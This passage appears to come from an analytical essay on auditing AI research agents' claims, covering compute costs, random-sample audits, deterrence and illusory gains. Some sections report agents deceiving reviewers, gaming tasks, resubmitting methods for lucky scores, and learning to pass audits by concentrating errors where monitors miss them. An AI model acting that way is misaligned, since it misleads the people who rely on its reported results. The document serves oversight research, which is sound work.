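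It is less clear how much a different model family helps. Yang, Li and Li describe one overnight run in which ARIS dropped claims that its evidence did not support, but they say this does not show that cross-family review is better. Evidence from peer review suggests that mixing families helps only up to a point. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Together the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named, and their combined ratings matched independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 people would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The comparison treats human opinion as the standard, so some of the "missed" weaknesses may not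 have been real.

Agreement between auditors is thus weak evidence that they are right, but their overlap gives a rough idea of how much they have missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) works through an invented case in which AI reviewers look for papers that experts would accept, and the same arithmetic applies to auditors looking for errors. Suppose two auditors find 36 errors each, including 6 that both found. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If they work independently, the first probably found about one in six of all the errors, so there are about 216 in total. Together the auditors found 66, so they missed about 150. If they tend to find the same errors, as models with shared blind spots would, they missed more than that.

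In ARIS, the research agent revises a paper until the reviewer's score passes a threshold, which gives the agent an incentive to deceive the reviewer. Yang, Li and Li warn that it will try various ways to do so. Such a reviewer is useful for improving a paper, but the final verdict should come from an auditor that the agent has not had a chance to practise on.

Human auditors also respond to incentives. In the ICML challenge, Hugging Face (2026) awarded 2 points for fully reproducing a claim, 2 for fully falsifying it, 1 for a small-scale reproduction and none for an inconclusive result. Rewarding reproduction and falsification equally was sensible, but the scoring gave teams with ambiguous results a reason to present them as more definite than they were. A separate prize for the best falsification may have strengthened that incentive. Audit organizers who want honest "undecided" verdicts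 have to give credit for them.

### A right of reply

If close to a third of accusations may be wrong, the producer should get a chance to answer before a verdict becomes final. This is partly a matter of fairness for human researchers, but with a research agent the main benefit is accuracy, because the producer may know where the relevant evidence is. In one DiscoveryAgent session, the auditing agent reported a numerical error in a paper. When a human participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number, the auditor recognised that it had compared two different quantities and withdrew the charge.

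A reply can also be persuasive without being right, and an agent can produce any number of them. It seems reasonable to limit the producer to one reply and to accept only what the auditor can check, such as a log entry, a line of code or an experiment to run. If the reply includes new results, those need their own audit. For example, the developers of min-p responded to criticism of their human evaluation by running a new one.

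Replies also favour the producer, which will contest wrong accusations but has no reason to mention flaws that the auditor missed. To offset this, the laboratory can re-audit a random sample of the claims that passed. In the base-rate example, 20 of the 740 claims that pass are bad. A sample of 100 would contain about three of them, enough to show that the auditor misses some bad claims but too few to measure the rate precisely.

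In the invented case, the agent might reply that the cropping was part of its method. The logs can show whether it chose the cropping deliberately, but the verdict would stay the same because the agent credited the improvement to the loss function. The agent could submit a new claim that the cropping adds 1.1 points. The auditor has tested that on only one dataset, so the new claim would have to go through the same steps as the first.

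## What the audit costs in compute and which claims to spend it on

Running these steps on every claim could easily take more compute than producing the claims did. The audit of the invented claim took fairly little because the auditor trusted the agent's logs and reused its 50 trials of the new loss. An auditor that could not trust the logs would have to rerun those trials, and would probably want more than three repeats.

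### A budget for the invented claim

The compute for each step is a product:

H100-hours = hours per run × methods × datasets × (tuning trials + repeats)

The dollar cost is the total hours times the hourly price, plus the auditor's model fees. The table uses $2 per H100-hour, the rate that Salunkhe and colleagues used for RECLAIM, and leaves out the model fees.

| Step | Runs | H100-hours | Cost |
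|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the score: new loss, 3 repeats | 3 | 6 | $12 |
| Retune: 2 losses, 50 trials and 5 repeats each | 110 | 220 | $440 |
| Null control: old loss in the new code, 5 repeats | 5 | 10 | $20 |
| 12 other datasets: 2 losses, 10 trials and 3 repeats each | 312 | 624 | $1,248 |
| Total | 430 | 860 | $1,720 |

The agent's own search took 55 runs, or 110 hours, not counting any ideas it abandoned. The audit therefore takes nearly eight times as much compute as the work it checks.

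Small changes to the protocol can greatly change the total. With 50 trials on each new dataset instead of 10, the last step alone would take 2,544 hours. Four-fold cross-validation with ten final runs, as in the metric-learning study, would raise the retuning step from 220 hours to 840.

For research on language-model systems, GPU time may be the wrong unit. In the rules for its ICML challenge, Hugging Face noted that the main expense for some papers is access to a proprietary model or a paid search service. An auditor would then use the fees for one run instead of the hourly GPU price. Teams could also substitute an open model of a similar class and still get full credit if they documented the change. That is reasonable when the paper's contribution doesn't depend on the particular model, but a claim about a prompt written for one model might not hold on another.

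### What audits have cost so far

Most published costs are for much smaller audits. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the cheapest kind, in which agents read papers and their code, without running anything, and predict what would go wrong for people trying to reproduce the results. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews papers and also runs some experiments when code is available. For comparison, *PaperBench* (2025) estimates that paying a human expert to grade one attempted replication would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

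| Work | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a paper and its code | Li and colleagues | $0.22 to $4.07 |
| Reviewing a paper with a hosted model | Zubeldia and colleagues | $0.34 to $2.41 |
| Checking a paper's claims, model fees only | *FactReview* | $3.20 |
| The same, for papers where an experiment finished | *FactReview* | $14.40 |
| Attempting one reproduction | Salunkhe and colleagues | $12.21 |
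| Grading one replication by hand | *PaperBench* | $1,200 |

Iversen and colleagues call the cost of AuditOwl's code audits reasonable, and judging by the prices of similar checks, it is probably a few dollars per paper. FabScore's costs probably vary more, since it runs code when reading does not settle a claim. Chen and colleagues ran it on a server with one H200 chip and say long experiments were hard to reproduce within practical limits.

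Most of the money goes to running experiments. GPU time made up 78% of RECLAIM's $4,835 total, and compute made up 72% of the $14.40 in *FactReview*. That $10.30 of compute looks high for a system limited to one hour and one A100 per paper, so its hourly rate was presumably well above $2, and the two totals are only roughly comparable.

A usable result also costs more than an attempt, because some attempts fail. The agents in RECLAIM made 73 confirmed reproductions, at a cost of $66 each. That figure excludes fees for the grading model, and it would fall if the agents succeeded more often, even if attempts cost the same. In *FactReview*, an experiment finished for 14 of the 28 papers with code, but only 8 yielded evidence that the system could use. The cost of those 14 papers works out to about $25 for each of the 8, not counting the 14 papers on which no experiment finished.

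Large reality checks cost much more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. If each had taken half an hour on an H100, which is only a guess, the total at $2 an hour would be about $46,000, or $730 for each method on each dataset.

Model fees are also falling quickly, at least for checks that mainly involve reading. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of detecting half of the errors in economics papers fell about 90-fold in a year. If chip prices don't fall nearly as fast, compute will make up a growing share of an audit's cost.

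### Why compute limits re-evaluation more than reproduction

The agents in RECLAIM used only 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available, an average of under 5 hours per attempt. They used an even smaller share on the largest tasks, averaging about 6 hours across the 48 attempts with a 96-hour allowance, and reproduced one result in those attempts. More hours would not have helped an agent that was running the wrong experiment or had given up.

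The benchmark's design also kept compute needs low. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported each claim, set the allowance to fit it, and excluded papers that needed more than 96 hours. Tighter limits can cause runs to fail. NatureBench, another benchmark they cite, gave every task four hours and attributed 24.4% of failed runs to insufficient time or budget.

An auditor can reproduce a score with a few runs, but re-evaluation needs many runs that all work. If one training run takes 96 hours, three repeats take 288 hours and cost $576. Retuning two methods, with 50 trials plus 5 repeats per method, takes 10,560 hours and costs about $21,000. That is slightly more compute than the 400 attempts in RECLAIM had available in total.

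Compute can be difficult to estimate. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the estimate directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 tasks. An auditor with the agent's logs can estimate it much more easily, because the logs show how long each run took.

### Cheaper designs and their risks

The auditor can often save most of the compute by leaving the largest step until last and skipping it if the earlier steps settle the claim. In the budget above, the first three steps take 236 hours and are enough to show that the new loss did not cause most of the invented gain. Skipping the other datasets would save the remaining 624 hours. The auditor would not learn whether the loss helps on those datasets, but the agent never claimed that it did.

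The auditor can also use less compute by stopping poor trials early. In successive halving, the auditor trains many configurations briefly, keeps roughly the better half, trains those for longer, and repeats. It could train 50 configurations for 15 minutes each, continue the best 25 to half an hour, the best 12 to an hour and the best 6 to the full two hours. This takes about 31 hours, compared with 100 for training all 50 in full. However, some settings start slowly and finish well, and a loss that depends on them would look worse than it is. With about 5 more hours, the auditor can finish three randomly chosen trials from those dropped in the first round and see whether any would have ranked near the top.

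Repairing broken code also has diminishing returns. Of the 56 experiments that *FactReview* planned, 24 gave valid results without repair. Three rounds of repair added 7, 4 and 1. An auditor with limited compute could reasonably stop after the second round, unless the claim depends on an experiment that still hasn't given a valid result.

Sequential testing means checking results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. In the invented case, three runs of each loss in the same code were enough to rule out a gain near 3 points. Continuing to 15 pairs of runs would cost another $96, only to find out whether the remaining 0.4 points are real.

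Stopping early to confirm a gain is riskier, because each look at the results adds another opportunity for a false positive. If an auditor tests at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches, the overall chance of a false positive is about 14%. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% at every look brings the overall chance back to 5%. The sign-flip test cannot reach that threshold with fewer than seven pairs, so an auditor using it has no reason to test for a gain before collecting seven.

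Smaller models and shorter training reduce every row of the budget. If each run took half an hour instead of two hours, the whole audit would take 215 hours. But the smaller experiment may give a different answer, as Yu and colleagues found in some reproductions and Wen and colleagues found with optimisers. A small-scale failure is a good reason to investigate a claim about large models further, but it should not settle whether the claim is true.

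### Storing baseline results

An auditor that already had tuned results for the old loss could skip 110 hours of retuning and 312 hours on the other datasets. The audit would then take 438 hours and cost $876. The saving would grow with the number of claims audited against the same old loss. If a laboratory audited 20 new losses this way, the baseline would add only 21 hours to each audit.

The stored results have to come from the same splits, preprocessing and training code as the new ones. Published scores rarely come with that guarantee, so a public record such as the graph-learning leaderboard is better for spotting weak baselines than for replacing runs. In the invented audit, a stored score for the old loss with ordinary cropping would have made the new loss look 1.5 points better, when most of that gain came from the change in cropping.

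Errors in a shared baseline also affect every audit that uses it. If its three repeats happened to score 0.3 points too low, every new loss would appear 0.3 points better than it is. More repeats help, and the laboratory only has to run them once. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points between runs, 20 repeats take 40 hours and reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.08 points. The auditor should also rerun the baseline once or twice in each audit, in case a software update has changed the scores.

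### Cheap checks for every claim

Even at $876, few laboratories would want to audit every claim. A better plan is to run low-compute checks on all of them and save the full audit for some. For the invented claim, the most useful check needs almost no compute. A script can count the trials in the logs, find 50 for one loss and 5 for the other, and flag the difference. It could also flag a claim that rests on a single run.

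A model can then read the code. The table shows how four models did on the 280 ICLR 2026 papers in *ReproRepo*. Li and colleagues compared each model's top ten predictions with problems users had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The third column shows how often at least one prediction was related to a reported problem, and the fourth shows how often at least one matched a reported problem exactly.

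| Model | Cost per audit | Related | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $0.22 | 82.1% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.29 | 89.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.26 | 89.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.07 | 86.5% | 52.0% |

Paying more did not reliably improve results. The "related" column is also a rather lenient measure, since the researchers included only papers with at least one reported problem and gave each model ten guesses. GPT-5.5 exactly matched only 25.4% of the individual problems. The reported problems were obstacles to reproduction, so the scores are little evidence of how well the models would detect an unfair comparison.

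Better instructions can be worth the extra cost. Zubeldia and colleagues report that detailed instructions roughly doubled Claude Code's detection of planted errors but made each review about five times as expensive. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) reports similar gains from adding layers of checks to a paper-writing system. Detection of planted fabrications rose from 14% for a single-pass draft to 69% with automatic checks, 81% with self-review and 92% with an adversarial reviewer. The automatic checks added the most to both detection and cost. The test used only 36 planted cases, so the last few percentage points of improvement could be due to chance.

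Reading the paper without the code saves compute but misses too many errors to be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues compared FabScore with the AI reviews of papers submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI as the main author. The reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the false or mismatched results that FabScore found.

Someone also has to review what the checks flag, and that may cost more than running them. In the *FactReview* study, people reviewing a paper with the system's report took 24.8 minutes, versus 95.6 without it, and found more problems. At $100 an hour, 24.8 minutes of review costs $41, about 13 times the $3.20 in model fees.

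### Full audits for a random sample

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 claims, each as expensive to audit as the invented claim. Auditing all of them would cost $1.72 million. If the cheap checks flag 200 claims, the laboratory could instead divide the work as follows.

| Work | Claims | Cost per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 1,000 | $3.20 | $3,200 |
| A person reviews the flagged claims | 200 | $41 | $8,200 |
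| Full audit of a random sample | 50 | $1,720 | $86,000 |
| Full audit of the most important claims | 20 | $1,720 | $34,400 |
| Total | | | $131,800 |

The random sample measures how often the agent's claims fail. If the laboratory audited only suspicious claims, it would not know how many bad ones looked fine. The sample also tests the checks that use little compute, by showing how many of the failed claims had passed them.

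If 15 of the 50 audited claims fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.13

or 13 points, so the rate among all 1,000 claims is probably between 17% and 43%. Halving the margin would take 200 audits and cost $344,000.

This calculation treats the auditor as perfect. If the auditor catches 90% of bad claims and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, as in the earlier example, a measured rate of 30% means about 25% of the claims are actually bad. The margin also grows to about 16 points.

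For comparison with real data, 39 of the FARS papers, or 28% of those reviewed, had integrity flags. But Tang and colleagues report that only 47 of 282 reviews, or 17%, raised such a problem, so at least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by just one reviewer. The failure rate would be much lower if two reviewers had to agree. A laboratory should decide what counts as a failure before it draws the sample.

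The 20 important claims should stay out of the estimate because nobody chose them at random. To pick them, the laboratory can ask what it would lose by believing a false one. If 25% of claims are bad and a full audit catches 90% of those, a $1,720 audit pays for itself when acting on a bad claim would waste more than about $7,600:

1,720 / (0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 7,600

A claim that would lead to a large training run easily passes this test, but even a very surprising claim fails it if nobody plans to use the claim. The calculation leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting a good claim, and including it would raise the threshold.

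*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for networks of research agents. Low-risk work gets simple checks for completeness and evidence, while work that affects later experiments or physical equipment gets independent review or goes to a person. *Clarus* also notes that audits introduce costs, delays and wrong judgments.

### When random audits deter

Random audits might also discourage false claims. Suppose that a false claim is worth G to whoever makes it, and that getting caught wipes out this gain and brings a penalty P. If the auditor checks a share a of claims and catches a share c of the false ones it checks, false claims stop paying when

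a × c × P > (1 − a × c) × G

With 50 audits per 1,000 claims and a 90% catch rate, a false claim has a 4.5% chance of being caught. To deter false claims, the penalty would have to be more than 21 times the gain, and the producer must not know in advance which claims the auditor will pick.

Such a large penalty is hard on honest producers. If the auditor wrongly rejects 10% of the good claims it checks, each good claim has a 0.5% chance of incurring the penalty, for an average loss of about 11% of G. Requiring a second, independent auditor to agree with the rejection could reduce the average loss to about 1% of G, but the penalty would have to be slightly larger because two auditors would agree to reject fewer bad claims than one would reject alone.

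Running a low-compute check on every claim is a more promising deterrent. If the check catches even 30% of false claims, adding it to the random audits raises the chance of getting caught to about 33%, and a penalty of roughly twice the gain is enough. This works only for errors the check can find. A producer could switch to errors it misses, which is another reason to keep some full audits.

All of this assumes a producer that responds to incentives. An agent has no salary or career, and usually starts its next task with no memory of the last audit. A penalty can still take several forms:

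- The developer can use audit results in training, so that failed claims earn less reward. Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates in this way.
- The laboratory can give less work to an agent whose claims often fail. In *Clarus*, audit results affect an agent's standing, which then influences who gets chosen for later projects.
- The company or person running the agent can lose money, access or reputation.

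Penalties are closest to ordinary deterrence, because the operator can anticipate them. Training and selection may also reduce careless errors, which the threat of a penalty would not. But training an agent against an auditor may teach it to satisfy that auditor without making its claims more accurate. The developer should keep a second auditor out of training and check whether the agent's claims fail that audit less often too.

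An agent's record can also go out of date when its model is updated, so a laboratory should tie the record to a specific model and its surrounding software and start sampling again when either changes.

There is little evidence yet that audits change how agents behave. The case study in *Clarus* tests whether the system can organise a research project with audits built in, but does not measure whether the audits make agents more honest. A laboratory could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its agents that they face a higher chance of an audit, then fully auditing equal samples from both groups.

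### Claims too expensive to audit in full

Claims about large pretraining runs are too expensive to audit in full. Suppose an agent claims a new optimiser improves a language model whose training takes a million H100-hours. One run costs $2 million. Running the new and old optimisers three times each would cost $12 million, and 50 tuning trials for each would add $200 million.

An auditor can still check parts of such a claim by scoring the saved model again, reading the code and searching the training data for test questions. It can also restart training from a saved checkpoint and see whether the model's error follows the logged curve. Replaying 1% of the run would cost $20,000. A match would be good evidence that the logs are real, but would not show that the optimiser caused the improvement.

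The auditor has to compare tuned optimisers on smaller models, at three or more sizes, and check whether the gain shrinks as the models grow. If the gain disappears, the claim is in serious doubt. If it holds steady, the claim is more believable, but the verdict at full size should remain "undecided" because nobody has made the comparison at that size.

The best time for an audit is before the large training run. A decision to spend $2 million on training is usually based on claims from much smaller experiments, and a full audit of one of those claims may cost only a few thousand dollars.

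## Illusory gains that the audit would still miss

The audit traced most of the invented gain to tuning and cropping because the auditor could make both the same for the two losses. It would have more trouble with a cause that the auditor cannot vary or does not think to vary. The table lists eight kinds of illusory gain that the audit could miss, ranked by the strength of the evidence that they occur, not by how much harm they do.

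| Rank | Why the gain misleads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every method shares a flaw in the data or scoring | Automated audits of many benchmarks, partly checked by people |
| 2 | The producer searched repeatedly on one test set | Controlled experiments, which mostly find small effects |
| 3 | The pretrained model has seen the test items | Direct tests of memory, with a dispute about how much they explain |
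| 4 | The gain fades in larger models | Measured cases, and some counterexamples |
| 5 | Nobody tried the strongest baseline | Cases discovered in hindsight |
| 6 | The number is right but the explanation is wrong | One well-studied debate, still open |
| 7 | Nobody can rerun the experiment | Clear examples, but no way to tell how many of the claims are false |
| 8 | The producer has learned to pass the audit | Mostly argument |

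### Flaws that every method shares

All three reality-check steps rely on test data and scoring code that may contain errors. If a scoring error favors one method, the retuned baseline will still lose, and the null control will still show that the method raises the score. Testing on other datasets helps only if they don't have the same error.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measures how common flawed benchmark tasks are. In its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent collects the files behind a task and another looks for problems in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading. The system rates a problem as major if the problem makes the task unsolvable. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it found major problems in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major problems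 ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, roughly a fifth of the tasks would have a major problem, but the sample came from only 12 leading benchmarks. The system also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently identified.

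These rates do not show how many published gains are illusory. An unsolvable task usually lowers every method's score equally, so the flaws to worry about are those that favour one method over another. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks. One task required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but its grading script checked for the drugs' names. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, and a method that led agents to write names would look like an advance. The benchmark's creators confirmed this defect and 11 others, all of which several rounds of human review had missed.

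Overlap between training and test data is another shared flaw. *Only Means Only* (2026) examines a dataset for image harmonisation, the task of making a pasted object match its background. The dataset's creators promised that no target photograph would appear in both the training and test sets, but 1,822 of the 7,404 test images use a photograph that is also in the training set. A similar overlap could affect the invented claim. *Learning Super-Features for Image Retrieval* (2022) reports that a popular training set of landmark photographs included the Eiffel Tower and other landmarks used as queries in two standard retrieval tests. A loss that encourages memorisation would gain more from such an overlap than one that doesn't.

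The auditor can also audit the benchmark before the claim. Tu and colleagues did this for 50 complex tasks for less than $15. The auditor can then use the saved outputs to compare the gain on flagged and unflagged items. On the harmonisation dataset, for example, it could rescore both methods on the 5,582 test images without the overlap. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the repeated photographs.

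### Repeated search on one test set

The agent in the invented claim disclosed its 50 trials. Suppose it had also tried 20 other loss functions, kept the one with the best test score and deleted the rest. New training runs would remove any luck in training, but the chosen loss may also happen to suit these particular test images, and that advantage would reappear in every rerun. Of the 24 research-agent systems that Ding and colleagues examined, a third did not disclose how many attempts they made and how they chose among them.

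Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this "winner's curse" in the search for better prompts. An automatic search produced a shortlist of prompts for each of eleven language models. Researchers would normally report the highest score on the shortlist. The proposed correction, SIREN, divides the test questions into two halves, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the result over ten random divisions. If prompt k scores Sₖ on the first half and Tₖ on the second, one division gives

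score = Σ wₖ × Tₖ, where wₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ)

On mathematics questions, the highest score exceeded the reference value for this rule by an average of 3.06 points after a random search and 1.43 points after a search with DSPy, a prompt-optimisation tool. Luck accounts for only part of these differences. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal, and a prompt that scores 0.30 gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 0.25. This puts the reference close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than average.

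For a more direct comparison, the researchers also picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The usual method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this split did, across mathematics and law questions and both kinds of search. An auditor who wants to know how well one chosen prompt works should use this simpler split.

When an agent searches in rounds, each new idea can also build on what earlier scores revealed about the test set. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose improvements to a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, all tested on the same 2,000 examples. One rule accepted the best-scoring proposal whenever it beat the current version, and 75 of the about 390 changes it accepted brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000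 examples. Under the worst rule tested, 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements.

Their remedy, REUSE, tells the agent only whether a proposal passed. It also divides a fixed risk of error, α, among all the comparisons that could have arisen. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K proposals per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

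With α at 5% and eight proposals per round, δ is about 0.16% in the first round. By round 50, after two accepted changes, it has fallen to about 3 in a trillion. REUSE accepted about 96 changes in 30 runs, and none were false.

But the false improvements did little damage. The classifier improved by 7.04 points with the simple rule and by 7.02 with REUSE. With the simple rule, the score on the reused examples overstated the total gain by 0.43 points, or by 0.15 points when the test set had 10,000 examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) likewise found little overfitting when Claude agents searched on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. With thousands of test examples, reusing them seems to inflate the measured gain by a point or less in most cases. That is small compared with the invented claim's 3.0 points, but it could easily account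 for the 0.4 points that the audit attributed to the new loss.

The best check is test data that played no part in the search. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent system that keeps separate data for searching, choosing the winner and final testing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that their agents' top score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. They also tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents never saw.

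If no new data is available, the auditor can try a test that Bertran and colleagues devised. One agent describes the winning method in at most 128 tokens, and a new agent rebuilds it from this description and the training data. A description that short should have room for a good idea but not for details of individual test items. The test flagged all 38 badly overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. But the researchers had deliberately provoked the overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Nobody has shown that the test can detect a score inflated by half a point.

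### Test items the model has already seen

Contamination means that test items were in the pretrained model's training data. Both methods in a comparison usually start from the same model, but one may draw out more memorised answers than the other, and the difference will look like an improvement.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave two models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

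| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could guess the exact wording of questions on the older tests but not on the newer ones. Skill at mathematics does not help much with this kind of guessing, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the older problems.

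This matters because researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models even when the rewards were meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

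Neither retuning nor a null control that left out the training would have exposed the flaw. Adding AMC and AIME 2024 would have made the claim look more general, although Qwen's training data seems to have included many of those problems too. A control with random rewards would have shown that something was wrong, but it can't be applied to the many methods that use no rewards.

The auditor can also use two more widely applicable checks: giving the model partial test items, which requires no training, or testing it on items written after its release. Newer models need checking too, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, though none in the Llama and OLMo models it tested. For the invented claim, the auditor could search the network's pretraining photographs for near-copies of the test images. If the developer hasn't released those photographs,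 the auditor would need to test the network on newly taken ones.

### Gains that fade in larger models

An auditor normally reruns an experiment at the model size the producer used, because larger runs take more compute. A gain that exists only in small models can therefore pass every step of the audit. For example, the speedups from new optimisers shrank as models grew.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more recent case involving research agents, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the strong model recovered, so 0 means it did no better than its teacher and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers achieved 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about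 $18,000.

The agents' best method would have done fairly well in an audit that used a wider range of datasets. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. But when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one method there and used a simple scoring procedure, so they may have missed a real effect. The production system also differed from the original setup in other ways besides model size.

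Other agent-made methods have held up better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to counter ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those larger models were still modest in size, since the original ones had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Testing a method at several model sizes can reveal a trend, but the gain may still disappear beyond the largest size tested. A laboratory should therefore run at least one comparison on the model it wants to improve before adopting the method. It could also let agents search on a larger model from the start, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model.

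### The baseline nobody tried

An auditor can retune only the baselines it knows about. Transformers looked good at long-range forecasting until somebody compared them with a single linear layer, and an auditor checking the results before then would probably have approved them.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a similar case in code evolution, where a language model rewrites programs over many generations and the system keeps the best ones. The paper compares two elaborate systems of this kind, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with two simple baselines on nine problems that involved finding better mathematical bounds. One baseline sampled programs independently and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The other took earlier attempts into account and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four,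 probably with a smaller budget.

All evidence of this kind comes from hindsight. Nobody can count the strong baselines that researchers have not yet found, so the size of the problem is unknown.

An auditor could give another agent the task, the data and a fixed budget, and ask it for the simplest method that matches the claimed score. The agent should not see the new method, which might steer it towards something similar. Agents seem well suited to this search. In Anthropic's experiment, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry as an attempt to game the task, but as a baseline it would have been a useful warning that the task could be solved without the teacher. A failed search is only weak evidence that no simple method exists,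 though a larger budget makes it somewhat stronger.

### The right number with the wrong explanation

A null control can show that the credited ingredient did not cause most of a gain without showing what did. In the random-reward experiments, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct ones, so the content of the rewards could not explain most of that gain. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

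| Explanation | Why random rewards might help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A limit on each training update favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code | The gain remains without the limit |
| Contamination | Training brings out memorised answers | The gain is just as large on new problems of the same type and difficulty |
| Model strength | A model that is already good at a task improves even with poor feedback | Equally strong models do not improve on new problems |

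The experiments so far do not settle the matter. The generated arithmetic problems were new to the model, but they were also a different kind of task from MATH-500. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, but that test was harder as well as newer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that some tests are contaminated but argues that a model's existing skill at a task predicts the effect better. Because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

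The explanation matters to anyone who wants to use the method, because the gain may carry over to new problems if it comes from the model's strength but will not if it comes from contamination. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by running an experiment for which they predict different results, such as testing random-reward training on new competition problems that match MATH-500 in difficulty. An auditor that cannot run such an experiment should report the number and leave the cause undecided.

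### Experiments nobody can rerun

Some claims depend on a model that its developer has changed or withdrawn. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports on sixteen agents that searched for new materials in a simulated setting. The transcripts identify the model only by an alias, "claude-opus-5". The researchers acknowledge that they can neither guarantee that all the agents used identical weights nor rerun the study on a fixed version. Other claims come from training runs too large to repeat.

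The correct verdict in these cases is "undecided". Readers may wrongly treat an unrefuted claim as one that has passed. The rate of illusory gains in this group is unknown, because measuring it would require the missing reruns.

Most of the remedy has to come before the experiment. A laboratory can require its agents to record the exact model version and save every output, so that an auditor can at least repeat the scoring. It can also ask for one run on an open-weight model, which will remain available. The materials study saved complete records, and the researchers suggest repeating it with a second model. This would test whether the finding holds beyond the first model, but a failure would not show that the original result was wrong.

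### Producers that learn to pass the audit

If developers train agents to pass an audit, or keep using those that do, the audit becomes another target for optimization. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agent does not intend it.

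Suppose an auditor catches 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another, and an agent's 100 bad claims are evenly divided between the two. The auditor rejects 50 of them. Of the 50 that pass, 45 contain the second kind of error. If the developer trains the next agent on claims that passed, and its bad claims have the same mix of errors as those 50, the auditor will catch only 18% of them. The pass rate will rise, and the agent will look more reliable than it is.

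Direct evidence is limited. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This shows that agents sometimes work on the score instead of the problem, but none of these agents had been repeatedly trained against an audit. The 2.4% figure also leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed.

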